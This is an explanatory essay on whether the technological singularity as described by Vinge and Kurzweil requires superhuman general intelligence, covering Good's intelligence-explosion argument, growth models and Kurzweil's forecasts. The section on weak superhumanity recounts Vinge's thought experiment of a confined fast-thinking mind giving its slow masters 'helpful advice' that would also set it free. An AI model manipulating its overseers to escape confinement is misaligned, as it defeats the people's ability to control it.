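# Whether the singularity of Vinge and Kurzweil requires a superhuman general intelligence, and what would count as one

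## What "singularity", "general" and "superhuman" mean

The technological singularity is a hypothetical event or period in which technology, driven in most versions by machine intelligence, advances so fast that human life cannot go on in its present form. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about accelerating progress, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". The science-fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge introduced the term in a 1983 opinion article. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) credits Vinge's 1993 essay and the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* with popularizing it.

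Vinge and Kurzweil both forecast a singularity, but they describe different things and give intelligence different roles. It is therefore unclear what would have to exist before either forecast could come true. It might take a superhuman general intelligence, a machine better than people at nearly every kind of thinking, or something much narrower might be enough. The question has become practical because, as Toby Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, leading AI companies increasingly talk about having AI systems design their own successors. Much of the disagreement comes from words that have several meanings.

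### Three meanings of "singularity"

In *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009), Anders Sandberg listed nine meanings of "singularity" and remarked that Vinge's essay alone uses several. Arguments about Vinge and Kurzweil rely mostly on three of them.

One meaning of "singularity" is a limit on prediction. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge describes a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), explained the reasoning with the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. To know where Deep Blue will move, you must play at its level, so to know what a superhuman mind will do, you must be at least as intelligent as it is. But a weak player who cannot name Deep Blue's next move can still predict quite safely that it will win. Similarly,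 people who cannot predict what a superhuman mind will do may still be able to predict the outcome.

"Singularity" can also mean very fast technical change. Better tools help people make better tools, so progress speeds up. The simplest curve for this is the exponential, on which a quantity doubles in a fixed interval, say every two years. No date on an exponential is special, because growing from one to two takes as long as growing from one million to two million. Anyone who places a singularity at a certain year on such a curve must therefore pick the year for some other reason, for instance because machines pass a human benchmark then.

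The mathematical meaning is stricter. Here a curve in a model rises without limit before a fixed date, and mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. Ord starts from the equation that economists commonly use for growth that feeds on itself:

dA/dt = kA^r

A stands for capability, k is a constant, and r sets how strongly present capability speeds up further gains. If r is 1, the curve is an ordinary exponential. If r is greater than 1, it is a hyperbola and reaches a vertical asymptote (a date at which the model's value is infinite). With r equal to 2, for example, each doubling takes half as long as the previous one. In a 1996 illustration that Chalmers quotes, Yudkowsky supposes that AI researchers need two years of their own working time to double the speed of computers, and that the researchers run on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year,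 then six months, then three months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

Sandberg found that "few, if any" people consider infinite progress plausible, and Ord is not sure that anybody working on these models believes in it. Physical limits would make a real process depart from the curve before the critical date. But the model can fit well over a large range of capabilities, just as an exponential can describe the early growth of an animal population that later runs out of food. Sandberg complains that readers see the word "singularity", think of infinity and dismiss the subject as unphysical.

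Extremely fast growth also does not imply a finite-time singularity. Ord's counterexample is dA/dt = A log A. Its solution is a double exponential, which eventually overtakes every ordinary exponential but stays finite at every date.

A person can accept one of these meanings and reject the others, though some combinations are hard to hold together. Yudkowsky's 2007 post makes this point against forecasts that extend current trends in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Those forecasts conflict with the strong version of Vinge's view, which holds that prediction fails after that arrival.

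### Good's argument

None of the three meanings explains why progress should run away. The usual explanation comes from the statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), a paper that most later authors date to 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". His argument then runs as follows:

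1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person in all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines can design better ones still, and the process repeats.

Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought that someone would more likely than not build one within the twentieth century.

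The first step only defines what would count as such a machine. The claim that one is possible needs separate support. One of Chalmers's arguments for it is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should in principle be able to produce it faster. The second step is hard to deny.

The word "better" in the third step depends on an inference that Chalmers makes explicit. If people designed the first machine, and it is a better designer than people are, then it can design something more intelligent than anything people can design. Since people designed the machine, it can design something more intelligent than itself. The argument has a gap, because Good compares the machine with individuals, whereas large organisations design computers. A machine could design better than each engineer in a company but not as well as the company as a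 whole.

The argument depends most on its fourth step, that the process repeats. Ord points out that this repetition is only implicit in Good's best-known passage, though Good wrote in the paper's abstract that "later machines will all be designed by ultra-intelligent machines". For the process to explode, each gain in intelligence must bring a comparable gain in the ability to design the next machine. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis and thinks it is the most promising place for an opponent to attack. Without it, Good's four steps could all be true and there would still be no explosion. If a 10% gain yields only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, each machine designs a better one without end, but the total improvement never passes about 21%.

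Chalmers adds that nearly any scale of intelligence on which the argument succeeds can be rescaled, perhaps logarithmically, so that the argument fails. A claim that intelligence will "explode" therefore needs a scale on which large numbers correspond to what people would recognise as a large difference.

Good's loop could produce steady exponential growth, a burst that fizzles out, or hyperbolic growth. Ord shows that for hyperbolic growth, the time each turn of the loop takes must also shrink rapidly towards zero. If every new machine needs a year of training and testing, a finite-time singularity cannot occur, however large the yearly improvement.

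### Generality and level

Good's definition requires a machine to *far surpass* people in *all* intellectual activities. "All" refers to generality, which is how many kinds of task a system can do. "Far surpass" refers to level, which is how well the system does them compared with a given group of people. Everyday talk of "more intelligent" machines mixes the two, but a few familiar cases show that one is a poor predictor of the other.

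| | Generality | Level |
|---|---|---|
| A chess engine such as Deep Blue | One game | Above the world champion |
| An ordinary adult | Very wide: conversation, planning, practical problems, learning a new job | Average, and well below the specialist in almost every field |
| A leading scientist | About as wide as the ordinary adult's | Among the best people alive in one field, much nearer to ordinary in most others |
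| Good's ultraintelligent machine | Every intellectual activity that people engage in | Far above the best person in each |

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* mentions Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the world chess champion, but holds that computers remain "far short of human intelligence". These claims are consistent because the second concerns the whole range of tasks, of which chess is only one. Vinge had observed in 1993 that chess programs could already beat almost all humans, and he did not think the singularity had therefore arrived.

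I think the scientist is the more instructive case for most readers, because people do call a great physicist more intelligent than the average adult. The two differ mainly in their level in a single field, and the physicist may be no better than anyone else at negotiating a lease or comforting a child. A system that does more than one thing can have a different level at each, so a single number can't describe its level.

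Chalmers sets that complication aside at first. He defines three thresholds: AI at least as intelligent as an average human, AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. All three concern the level of intelligence and presuppose a single measure that ranks every system. Chalmers acknowledges that someone might deny that such a measure exists. A single measure also doesn't show how general a system is, since the chess engine and the physicist each receive one score.

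"Superhuman" also needs a stated human standard, which could be the average adult, the best specialist, a large organisation or humanity as a whole. Good's wording requires a machine to surpass *any* man in *all* his activities, so it must beat the best mathematician at mathematics and the best novelist at writing novels, but it does not have to beat a research institute. Speed complicates the standard further, because a machine that did a year of competent engineering in an afternoon would look superhuman to its competitors, even though Chalmers stipulates that greater speed alone does not make a mind more intelligent.

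A superhuman general intelligence has to exceed the stated human standard across a wide range of tasks. Deep Blue doesn't qualify because it only plays chess, and neither does an ordinary adult, who can do many tasks but not above that standard. Developers could work towards one by widening the range of a system that already excels at a few tasks, or by improving a system that does many tasks passably.

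### Three senses of "requires"

The claim that a singularity requires superhuman general intelligence can be true by definition, just as regicide requires a king. It can be a causal claim, like the claim that fire requires oxygen. Or it can loosely mean that superhuman general intelligence is the most likely route to a singularity, though other routes are possible.

Different evidence bears on each kind of claim. Experiments cannot refute a definition, so we can only ask whether an author uses the word that way and whether the definition picks out something worth forecasting. A single workable path without the supposed requirement is enough to refute a causal claim. A claim about the most likely route can still be true if such a path exists, as long as the path is improbable.

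Vinge makes several different kinds of claim about superhuman intelligence. He calls superhumanity "the essence of the Singularity", which is a definition. He also calls the creation of greater-than-human intelligence the "precise cause" of the coming change. This is a causal claim, but it doesn't say that such intelligence is necessary, just as lightning can cause a forest fire without being the only thing that can. Finally, he thinks that joining people with computers is probably "a much easier road" to superhumanity than building an AI on its own. This is a judgement about routes, and on the one he thinks is easier, no machine needs to be superhuman by itself.

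A causal claim must also specify when superhuman general intelligence appears. It might have to exist before runaway progress can start, as in Good's argument, or runaway progress might produce it. In the second case, it could be present in every singularity without being needed to start one.

So the answer can differ by sense and by author. Someone who defines the singularity by the pace of change doesn't require superhuman minds by definition, but may still believe that only they could sustain that pace.

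For Vinge, the singularity is the arrival of minds greater than human, in machines, networks or enhanced people. Kurzweil expects machines to reach human level first, and then people to merge with them and total computation to increase enormously. On a narrower reading of Good's argument, machines need only be skilled at improving AI, because the self-improvement loop uses only the ability to design machines. A fourth view is that all intelligence, including human intelligence, is specialised, so generality is the wrong thing to test for.

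## Vinge: the singularity is the arrival of superhuman minds

Vinge was a mathematician at San Diego State University when he wrote the 1993 essay for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He forecast that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and he named four ways in which they might do it:

- Engineers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
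- Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity.
- Interfaces between people and computers become so close that the users may reasonably count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Only the first route leads to a standalone artificial mind. Networks and interfaces keep people as part of the system, and the biological route leads to a more intelligent person. Vinge treats the number of routes as a reason for confidence, since any one of them would be enough. But a long stall in computer hardware would hold back all four. The first three depend on better hardware, and Vinge added in a later reprint that the fourth does too, indirectly.

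Vinge calls the routes through networks and interfaces intelligence amplification. He thinks it is easier than pure AI because the hardest development problems are already solved in people, so building outward from a human mind should take less work than finding out what a mind is and then constructing one. Some of the projects he proposes are modest, such as software that makes a team more effective than its members, or chess tournaments that admit pairs of people and programs. Others involve direct links into the brain, where even 100 bits per second would help stroke victims who must otherwise pick words from menus. He thought the Internet was moving fastest and "may run us into the Singularity before anything else", a remark missing from his *Technological Singularity* (1993), a slightly revised version of the essay.

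On this route the machine can be quite narrow. When a person and a chess program play as a team, the program calculates and the person decides which calculations are worth doing. In notes for a talk, Vinge (2010) paraphrases the novelist David Brin's idea that the computer acts as an extra layer of cortex while the human part supplies desires and goals.

### Why technical riches are not enough

Vinge calls superhumanity the essence of the Singularity in a comment on von Neumann, whose "essential singularity" he takes to mean ordinary progress that keeps speeding up. Without superhuman minds, Vinge writes, the result would be "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". If engineers cured most diseases and made energy nearly free within ten years, but people were still the most intelligent beings, there would have been no singularity by Vinge's definition, whether or not the people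 living through those years could tell the difference between that progress and a singularity.

The essay is less clear-cut than this suggests, because Vinge later says that the "intellectual runaway" is the essence of the Singularity. A superhuman mind could arrive without a runaway if, for example, a laboratory built one mind somewhat better than any human mind and neither the builders nor the mind could make the next improvement. In 1998, replying to a group of commentators, Vinge in effect chose the superhuman mind over the runaway as the defining feature. He reduced his position to the claims that creating superhuman intelligence looked plausible if technical progress went on for some years more, and that its existence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. Near-vertical growth was only a plausible side effect, and nothing had to become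 infinite. A superhuman mind that could not improve itself would therefore seem to count, provided that people found its work hard enough to understand.

In the same replies, Vinge also agrees with the philosopher Nick Bostrom that nanotechnology (here, machinery that builds things molecule by molecule) would not lead to a singularity without superintelligence. Tools and design problems would become so complex that progress as a whole would level off.

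### A world where nothing wakes up

Vinge describes what we would see if the singularity were not going to happen. Hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because people could not automate the design work needed to improve it further. Computers would be very powerful by then, and signal processing might be so good that digital equipment seemed analog, but nothing would ever wake up. People would probably see this as a golden age, and it would also be the end of progress. Vinge compares this with the future that the biologist Gunther Stent predicted in 1969. Stent allowed that transhuman intelligence would be enough to upset his projections.

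Vinge takes the possibility seriously, partly because nobody knew how much computing a brain does. At a 1992 workshop held by the computer maker Thinking Machines Corporation, a minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most researchers assumed, in which case the gap could be a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every two years, the smaller gap closes in about 20 years and the larger in about 66. Most participants expected computers to match the brain's computing power in ten to forty years, between 2002 and 2032, which is almost the same as Vinge's own window for the singularity.

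By 1998 Vinge thought software was the more likely obstacle. His half-serious "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law" holds that the maximum effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of that of hardware. Exponential growth in hardware would then yield linear gains in software, and large software projects would keep failing. He said a sign of the opposite outcome would be engineers turning to nondeterministic methods borrowed from biology, with the most powerful systems becoming easiest to describe in animal terms within ten or fifteen years.

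Neural networks, which developers train on examples rather than program line by line, arguably fit that description. Hardware performance did not level off on the essay's schedule either. In 2010 Vinge could point to machines that performed a quadrillion operations per second, still in line with the roboticist Hans Moravec's projections.

In the 1993 version of this scenario, progress stops because people fail to automate design, which is a narrower failure than failing to create superhuman minds. A system that could design chips and software but little else would remove the obstacle without being superhuman in general, and Vinge does not discuss that case.

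### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge distinguishes two kinds of superhumanity while arguing that nobody could keep a superhuman mind locked up. He asks you to imagine being confined to your house, with limited data access, by masters who think a million times more slowly than you do. Over some years of your own time, you could come up with "helpful advice" that would also set you free. Vinge calls this fast thinking weak superhumanity.

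At a million times human speed, a mind would do about 19,000 years of thinking in one week of outside time. It could spend ten years planning an escape in just over five minutes of outside time. If its master took ten seconds to say a sentence, the prisoner would experience a wait of nearly four months. Vinge supposes that such a mind would probably burn out in a few weeks of outside time, after thinking for several times the length of recorded history.

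Strong superhumanity is more than a human-level mind running faster. Vinge admits that it is hard to say what it would be like, but he argues for the difference by imagining a dog's mind run at very high speed and asking whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. At a million times normal speed, those years would pass in less than nine hours, and the dog would presumably gain only more experience of being a dog. In the original text, Vinge adds that a dog mind "cleverly rewired" before the speed-up might be different, so what matters is how the mind is built.

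The comparison fits people less well than dogs because people, unlike dogs, study minds and try to build them. A laboratory of human-equivalent minds with 19,000 years to work might or might not find the rewiring that would make them strongly superhuman. By Vinge's account, the philosopher Max More found human-level AI relatively plausible and superintelligence much more remote. Faster hardware is enough to make a human-equivalent mind weakly superhuman, but making it strongly superhuman requires a discovery about minds that nobody has made.

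Vinge's forecast of unpredictability depends on the strong kind of superintelligence. He writes that the best guesses about the world after the singularity come from thinking about this kind, although many speculations about superintelligence assume the weak kind. He expects strongly superhuman minds to communicate at bandwidths far beyond speech, to copy and merge pieces of themselves, and to expand or shrink their self-awareness to suit a problem. A human-equivalent mind on a fast computer need not do any of this. A person could have the same thoughts given enough time, so people could in principle understand its work afterwards, even if they could never keep up.

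When Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated his ideas by email, Vinge applied the distinction to uploads, which are human minds copied from brains into computers. He said that uploads in their most conservative form would be only weakly superhuman, because they would not become greater within themselves. But to the outside world, he said, a form of superhumanity would still exist. Weak superhumanity therefore seems to satisfy his definition, though it gives little support to his claim about unpredictability.

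Vinge's forecast of rapid progress rests mostly on speed. Natural selection tests each solution in the real world, while people can run through "what if's" in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argues that machines running such simulations even faster would bring a change as great as the one from animals to humans. But he attributes that earlier change to an ability that animals mostly lack, and his own dog example suggests that speeding up a mind does not give it new abilities. The analogy therefore supports a large acceleration better than it supports such a deep change.

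### A PhD with a workstation

Vinge gives no test for superhuman intelligence and no list of abilities that a superhuman mind would have. His essay's only remark about measurement suggests that a top score on a written intelligence test would not be enough. Even in 1993, he writes, a person with a PhD and a good computer workstation "could probably max any written intelligence test in existence". He offers this as a sign of how far intelligence amplification had already come. If such a score made a mind superhuman, the singularity would have arrived by 1993, but Vinge said he would be surprised to see it before 2005.

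A defender of Vinge could reply that a perfect score shows only that the team has reached the test's ceiling. Psychologists design these tests to rank unaided individuals, and the cleverest individuals also score near the ceiling. This reply is fair, but it leaves the essay without a measure of superhuman intelligence. The description of the interface route doesn't provide one. It requires only that observers may "reasonably" consider the users superhuman, and reasonable observers could disagree about any particular user.

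Groups make the difficulty worse. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) calls humanity as a whole "already a greater-than-human source of wisdom". In the 1998 email debate, Damien Sullivan repeated the point that no one person fully understands a Boeing 747, and argued that companies already make things too large for any single mind to grasp. He concluded that, as far as superhuman accomplishments go, the singularity had already happened or was under way. Vinge recalled an audience member at a 1982 AI conference who thought that one version of the singularity, in which humanity and its machines form a single organism, had occurred centuries ago.

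If a company or a well-equipped scientist counts as superhuman, then superhuman minds have already arrived. To keep the singularity in the future, Vinge needs a condition that excludes these cases. Defining superhuman minds as those whose progress ordinary people cannot follow would make the claim that the singularity requires them circular, because it would define them by the singularity itself.

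Vinge suggests a better condition in his 2010 talk, where he describes creatures who surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension". The PhD with the workstation fails this condition, because a 1993 computer did not improve most of its owner's creative abilities. A company probably fails it too, since committees seldom write better novels than the best novelist. Under this condition, the singularity requires superhuman general intelligence, much as Good's ultraintelligent machine does. But that intelligence need not be a machine, because Vinge says people may "create (or become)" these creatures.

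### Must posthuman minds be incomprehensible?

In 1998, the economist Robin Hanson asked 34 people to comment for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, and 13 did. Vinge replied, and a two-week open discussion followed on the Extropians email list. In Vinge's experience, critics had usually doubted that anyone could build a human-equivalent mind, but these commentators more often disputed his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

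Hanson's central point, as Vinge restates it, was that a creature with human-level cognition can understand higher levels at least in a general way, though perhaps slowly. A goldfish fails to understand people because it lacks human-level cognition, so it is a poor model for a human facing a superhuman mind.

Vinge answered that he had no "killer argument" against this. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more "level-headed" view increasingly plausible. On this view, the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a human's, but it would make decisions using extraordinarily good intuition supplied by a huge non-conscious organisation beneath it. People already depend on mental processes they are unaware of, so this mind would be an extension of a familiar one. The view fits awkwardly with the 1993 description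 of machines that "wake up", because the superhuman part of this mind is not conscious.

Hal Finney, a programmer, raised a different objection to the common comparison that a posthuman will be to a human as a human is to an insect. He replied that insects have a working model of the world, which accounts for people reasonably well at its own level of detail. Butterflies avoid large animals, including humans, some of whom want to catch them. Lice and cockroaches thrive around people without predicting much of what people do. Humans might likewise predict some posthuman behaviour without understanding the thoughts behind it.

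Finney's argument is effective against the claim that nothing can be known. But it is less reassuring than it seems, because a butterfly that avoids large animals still has no defence against insecticide.

Vinge was by then defending the milder claim that progress would be less understandable than before. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, found that claim hard to object to and disputed the timing instead. He wrote that most thoughtful people would agree that descendants who kept improving their technology for a billion years might produce minds that are very difficult for us to imagine. Vinge expected superhuman AI within a few decades and such minds within a few years after that. Hanson took Vinge's argument for this speed to be that progress goes faster when the processors involved run faster. He objected that progress accelerated greatly over the past hundred thousand years while brains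 ran at the same speed, and that computers became vastly faster during the twentieth century without much effect on economic growth.

Finney suggested that computers might matter only once their total power exceeds that of all human brains. Hanson replied that an economy growing as fast as computing power might then double every two years, but he was not sure even that would be fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

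Vinge would not tie his concept to any particular speed. He listed a hard takeoff, a soft takeoff and no singularity at all as possibilities, with many mechanisms for each. Hanson conceded, complaining that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". That describes Vinge's definition fairly well. The singularity would still have happened, though in a milder form than Vinge expected, if posthuman minds proved intelligible in outline or the changes took decades. It would not have happened without superhuman minds, however fast the economy grew.

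Unpredictability also depends on who is predicting. In the same debate, Vinge agreed that a person who became superhuman would see something more like a horizon, which moves back as the traveller advances. He kept the word "singularity" because he expected a change about as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, and because he doubted that the being who existed afterwards would still be the same person.

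### The window from 2005 to 2030

Vinge gave explicit years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such thirty-year forecasts for thirty years. He based the dates largely on the trend in hardware and kept them in his later talks, which focus more on how sudden the change would be. His 2005 talk distinguishes soft from hard takeoffs. A soft takeoff lasts years, and people may dispute when it began and ended; Vinge cites Kurzweil's book as an example. A hard takeoff might last less than 100 hours and have no obvious precursors. Vinge thought a hard takeoff plausible, perhaps likely, and found it very difficult to be optimistic about. In September 1998 he had rated a very hard takeoff, arising from networks of many small devices, as the most likely outcome. He rated no singularity, because programmers never learn to manage complexity, as the second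 most likely.

Vinge returned to the hard takeoff in *Signs of the singularity* (2008), an essay for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. In a passage that Gizmodo quoted, researchers run an experiment that finally works, and it transforms the world within hours. Vinge gives two reasons to take this seriously. Malicious software can spread fast, as the Slammer worm did when it crossed the Internet in minutes in 2003, and humans, once they arose, could change things orders of magnitude faster than other animals could. Slammer shows how quickly copies of a finished program can spread, but the worm did not become more intelligent as it spread. The rise of humans was fast by the standards of natural selection but still took many thousands of years.

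By 2010 Vinge had left biology off his main list of paths to the singularity and added "Digital Gaia", a world full of tiny networked sensors and processors. He had also come to think that the Cambrian explosion, when many kinds of complex animals appeared about half a billion years ago, might be a closer precedent than the rise of humans. In that case, the singularity would produce many different kinds of mind. He still called the singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for the near future, on the schedule he had given in 1993.

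Vinge died in 2024, and as of October 2026 his window for the singularity ends in a little over four years. Whether he was right may depend as much on which of his standards is applied as on what the machines can do. By the standard of the 2010 talk, the singularity will not have arrived by 2030 if people are still ahead in even one intellectual or creative dimension. The interface route sets a looser standard, and a scientist who works all day with AI systems might already count as superhuman under it.

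## Kurzweil: human-level machines, then merger and multiplied computation

Ray Kurzweil expects machines to overtake the best people in most fields by 2029, but he uses the word "singularity" for what he expects by 2045, when people will have joined their brains to such machines and computing power will have grown far beyond that of all human brains. By Vinge's definition, the singularity could therefore come by 2029 in Kurzweil's forecast, sixteen years before Kurzweil's own date for it.

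Kurzweil, an inventor of text- and speech-recognition systems, has defined the singularity in several ways. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he described it as a future period of technological change so fast and deep that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". The book's front flap instead emphasizes the merger of people and machines: "The merging is the essence of the Singularity". But in a question-and-answer piece about the book, Kurzweil called this merger "just the precursor" and placed the singularity at the point when machines redesign themselves so quickly that "unenhanced human intelligence will be unable to follow it".

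In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil again makes the merger central. He expects people to merge with AI and gain "millions of times the computational power that our biology gave us", and adds, "This event is what I mean by the Singularity."

The two books give broadly the same sequence:

- By 2029, a computer passes a strict Turing test, in which judges chat by text with a computer and with people and try to tell which is which.
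- In the early 2030s, the computers that the world builds in one year match the computing capacity of all human brains.
- During the 2030s, people connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the part of the brain most responsible for higher thought, to computers in the cloud.
- By 2045, these connections have multiplied human intelligence by many millions.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil bases every date in this sequence on a trend he calls the law of accelerating returns. In his essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) complained that earlier generations expected the future to be much like their present. In his 2024 version of the law, information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. For example, engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's chips.

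His main evidence is a chart of how much computing a dollar buys, adjusted for inflation. In Science Friday's interview *'The Singularity Is Nearer,' Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he said that a dollar bought 0.000007 calculations per second in 1939, when machines used relays. Engineers later moved to separate transistors and then to integrated circuits, and the trend continued through each change. In Kurzweil's account, every technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly, then fast, then levelling off. As it levels off, the pressure to find a successor grows, and the successive S-curves add up to one long exponential.

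The chart is good evidence about the past, but calling the trend a law adds the claim that a successor will always turn up in time, which the chart cannot establish. Theodore Modis, who studies growth curves, argued that the whole trend may be one large S-curve. If so, he estimated, a quantity at the apparent "knee" of the curve can grow only about another hundredfold. Kurzweil writes that the world entered the "sharply steepening part" of the curve in the early 2020s, but an exponential has no such part.

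Kurzweil estimates that the laws of physics would allow a one-kilogram computer to perform 10^42 calculations per second without producing much heat. That is ten quadrillion times the speed he expects $1,000 to buy in 2045.

### The arithmetic behind 2045

Kurzweil arrives at 2045 by comparing one year's production of computers with all human brains together:

1. A computer needs about 10^16 calculations per second to do the work of one brain, so ten billion people have about 10^26 between them.
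2. By the mid-2040s, 1,000 dollars will buy 10^26 calculations per second, as much as all those people have.
3. The world will spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing, which is a billion times 1,000 dollars. That buys 10^35 calculations per second.
4. Dividing 10^35 by 10^26 gives a billion, so one year's new computers will have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

Kurzweil expected 1,000 dollars to buy 10^17 calculations per second by the early 2030s. At that price, he calculated, the computing capacity produced in a year would equal that of all living human brains. He says this will not be the singularity because human intelligence will not yet have expanded profoundly.

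AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), a reconstruction of the argument by a research project on the future of AI, questions that choice. AI Impacts asks why matching all of humanity every year would not transform society if exceeding it a billionfold would. It suggests that the billion makes more sense as an upper limit, by which point something disruptive should already have happened. The ratio also depends on the estimate for a single brain. Kurzweil says that simulating the fine detail inside every neuron would take 10^19 calculations per second, which would reduce the billion to a million.

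The second step can be checked against later prices. In 2005, Kurzweil forecast that 1,000 dollars would buy 10^16 calculations per second by 2020. In the 2024 interview with Science Friday, he put the latest figure at 135 billion calculations per second per dollar, but he also said the figure had risen 75-quadrillionfold since 1939, which implies about 525 billion. By these figures, 1,000 dollars bought roughly 20 to 75 times less computation than he had forecast for 2020. Inflation explains only a small part of the gap.

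The shortfall matters more for the 2045 date. Reaching 10^26 calculations per second for 1,000 dollars would take another 37 to 40 doublings. At the doubling time Kurzweil now gives, about sixteen months, that would take until about 2075. To reach it by 2045, the doubling time would have to fall to six or seven months.

Kurzweil's original forecast included this kind of acceleration. Going from 10^17 in the early 2030s to 10^26 in the mid-2040s takes thirty doublings in about thirteen years, or one every five months. He argues that computing grows doubly exponentially, so the time between doublings shrinks, because a successful technology attracts larger budgets, which fund faster progress.

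In a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec, Kurzweil thought a finite-time singularity unlikely and doubly exponential growth more likely. Ord shows that such growth stays finite at every date. In 2024 Kurzweil repeated that the word "singularity" is a metaphor and that rates of change will not become infinite.

But the recent record shows no such acceleration. In 2005 he said that computing power per dollar doubled about every year. At that rate it would have grown roughly 260,000-fold in eighteen years, but by his later count it grew 11,200-fold. He told Science Friday that the chart is "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph", which means ordinary exponential growth, since a double exponential would curve upwards on such a graph.

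Kurzweil could reply that machines will soon help design computers, and that better software gets more out of each calculation, a gain that a chart of hardware prices does not show. Both could bring the date forward. Even so, 2045 depends on an acceleration that has not yet appeared in the trend he cites for it.

### From computation to intelligence

Kurzweil's estimate uses only numbers of calculations per second, but he concludes that the *intelligence* created in 2045 will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today.

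One of Kurzweil's examples shows why that does not follow. The particles in a one-kilogram rock change state so often that, by a generous count, the rock performs about 10^42 calculations per second. That is ten million times the output he forecasts for all the computers built in 2045. But Kurzweil says these calculations do no useful work, because the rock's structure is effectively random.

To get from computation to intelligence, the argument needs two more assumptions. The first is that software exists that turns calculations into thought about as efficiently as a brain does. The second is that intelligence grows in proportion to the computation that supports it. Kurzweil accepts the first and devotes much of the 2005 book to it, calling hardware capacity "necessary but not sufficient". He mostly takes the second for granted.

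The second part is doubtful even for people. The human population has grown about fivefold since 1900, and the total computing capacity of human brains has grown with it. More people make more discoveries, but nobody would say that this growth alone has made humanity five times more intelligent. A billion times the computation might likewise produce an enormous number of human-level minds, or one human-level mind running very fast. Vinge's example of the speeded-up dog raises the same difficulty.

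### Allen's complexity brake

In 2005 Kurzweil planned to get the software by reverse-engineering the brain. He argued that the resolution of scanners was doubling every year and that researchers already had working models of a couple of dozen brain regions. He called it conservative to expect effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s.

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen objected in 2011 that this kind of progress slows itself down. As researchers go deeper into a natural system such as the brain, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories for each further advance. Allen called this the complexity brake. Computers can keep getting faster while the understanding needed to program them with human-like intelligence lags behind. The neuroscientist David Linden similarly complained that Kurzweil confuses collecting biological data with gaining biological insight.

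Kurzweil replied, as he had argued in the 2005 book, that the brain's design cannot be impossibly complex because the genome contains it. After compression, the genome holds only thirty to one hundred million bytes of unique information, less than the program file for Microsoft Word. Much of the brain's structure is also repetitive. For instance, the genome describes the basic wiring of the cerebellum once, and the growing brain copies that pattern billions of times.

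This reply limits how much information goes into building a brain, but it gives little indication of how long scientists will need to understand the result, because a short set of instructions can produce something very hard to analyse. Kurzweil himself says that a brain becomes about a billion times more complex than its genome as it interacts with the world. AI Impacts regards how fast scientists' understanding of the brain grows as a key disagreement between Kurzweil and other commentators, and says that settling it would require better measures of progress in neuroscience.

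Events have since favoured each man on a different point. Allen was closer to the truth about neuroscience, because there were still no effective models of the whole human brain by the mid-2020s. The complexity brake slowed that route to AI, but most developers did not take it. They trained large neural networks on examples instead. Kurzweil writes that this approach "allows you to solve problems without understanding them", and says it became practical in the mid-2010s, once hardware was cheap enough.

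It may matter more for the next stage. Engineers who want to extend the neocortex into the cloud will have to know a good deal about how it represents a thought, whereas a language model can work without anyone knowing this.

### The test for 2029

Turing described his test in 1950 without saying how long the conversations should last or how expert the judges should be. A test consisting of a five-minute chat with an inattentive judge would be easy to pass. Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor therefore wrote their own rules when they made a bet in 2002. Kurzweil wins if a computer passes by the end of 2029, and Kapor wins otherwise. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), the stake is 20,000 dollars, which goes to a charity of the winner's choice.

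Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, gives the rules. Three judges each interview one computer and three people by text message, for two hours apiece, which makes 24 hours of interviews in every trial. The computer must then meet two conditions:

- At least two of the three judges decide that it is human.
- The judges rank all four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank is at least as high as that of two of the three people.

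The second condition makes the test harder because a computer that two judges narrowly accepted could still fail if the real people seemed more human to them. The rules also exclude anyone whose intelligence a machine has enhanced, even an external computer, so Vinge's PhD with a workstation could not be one of the human participants.

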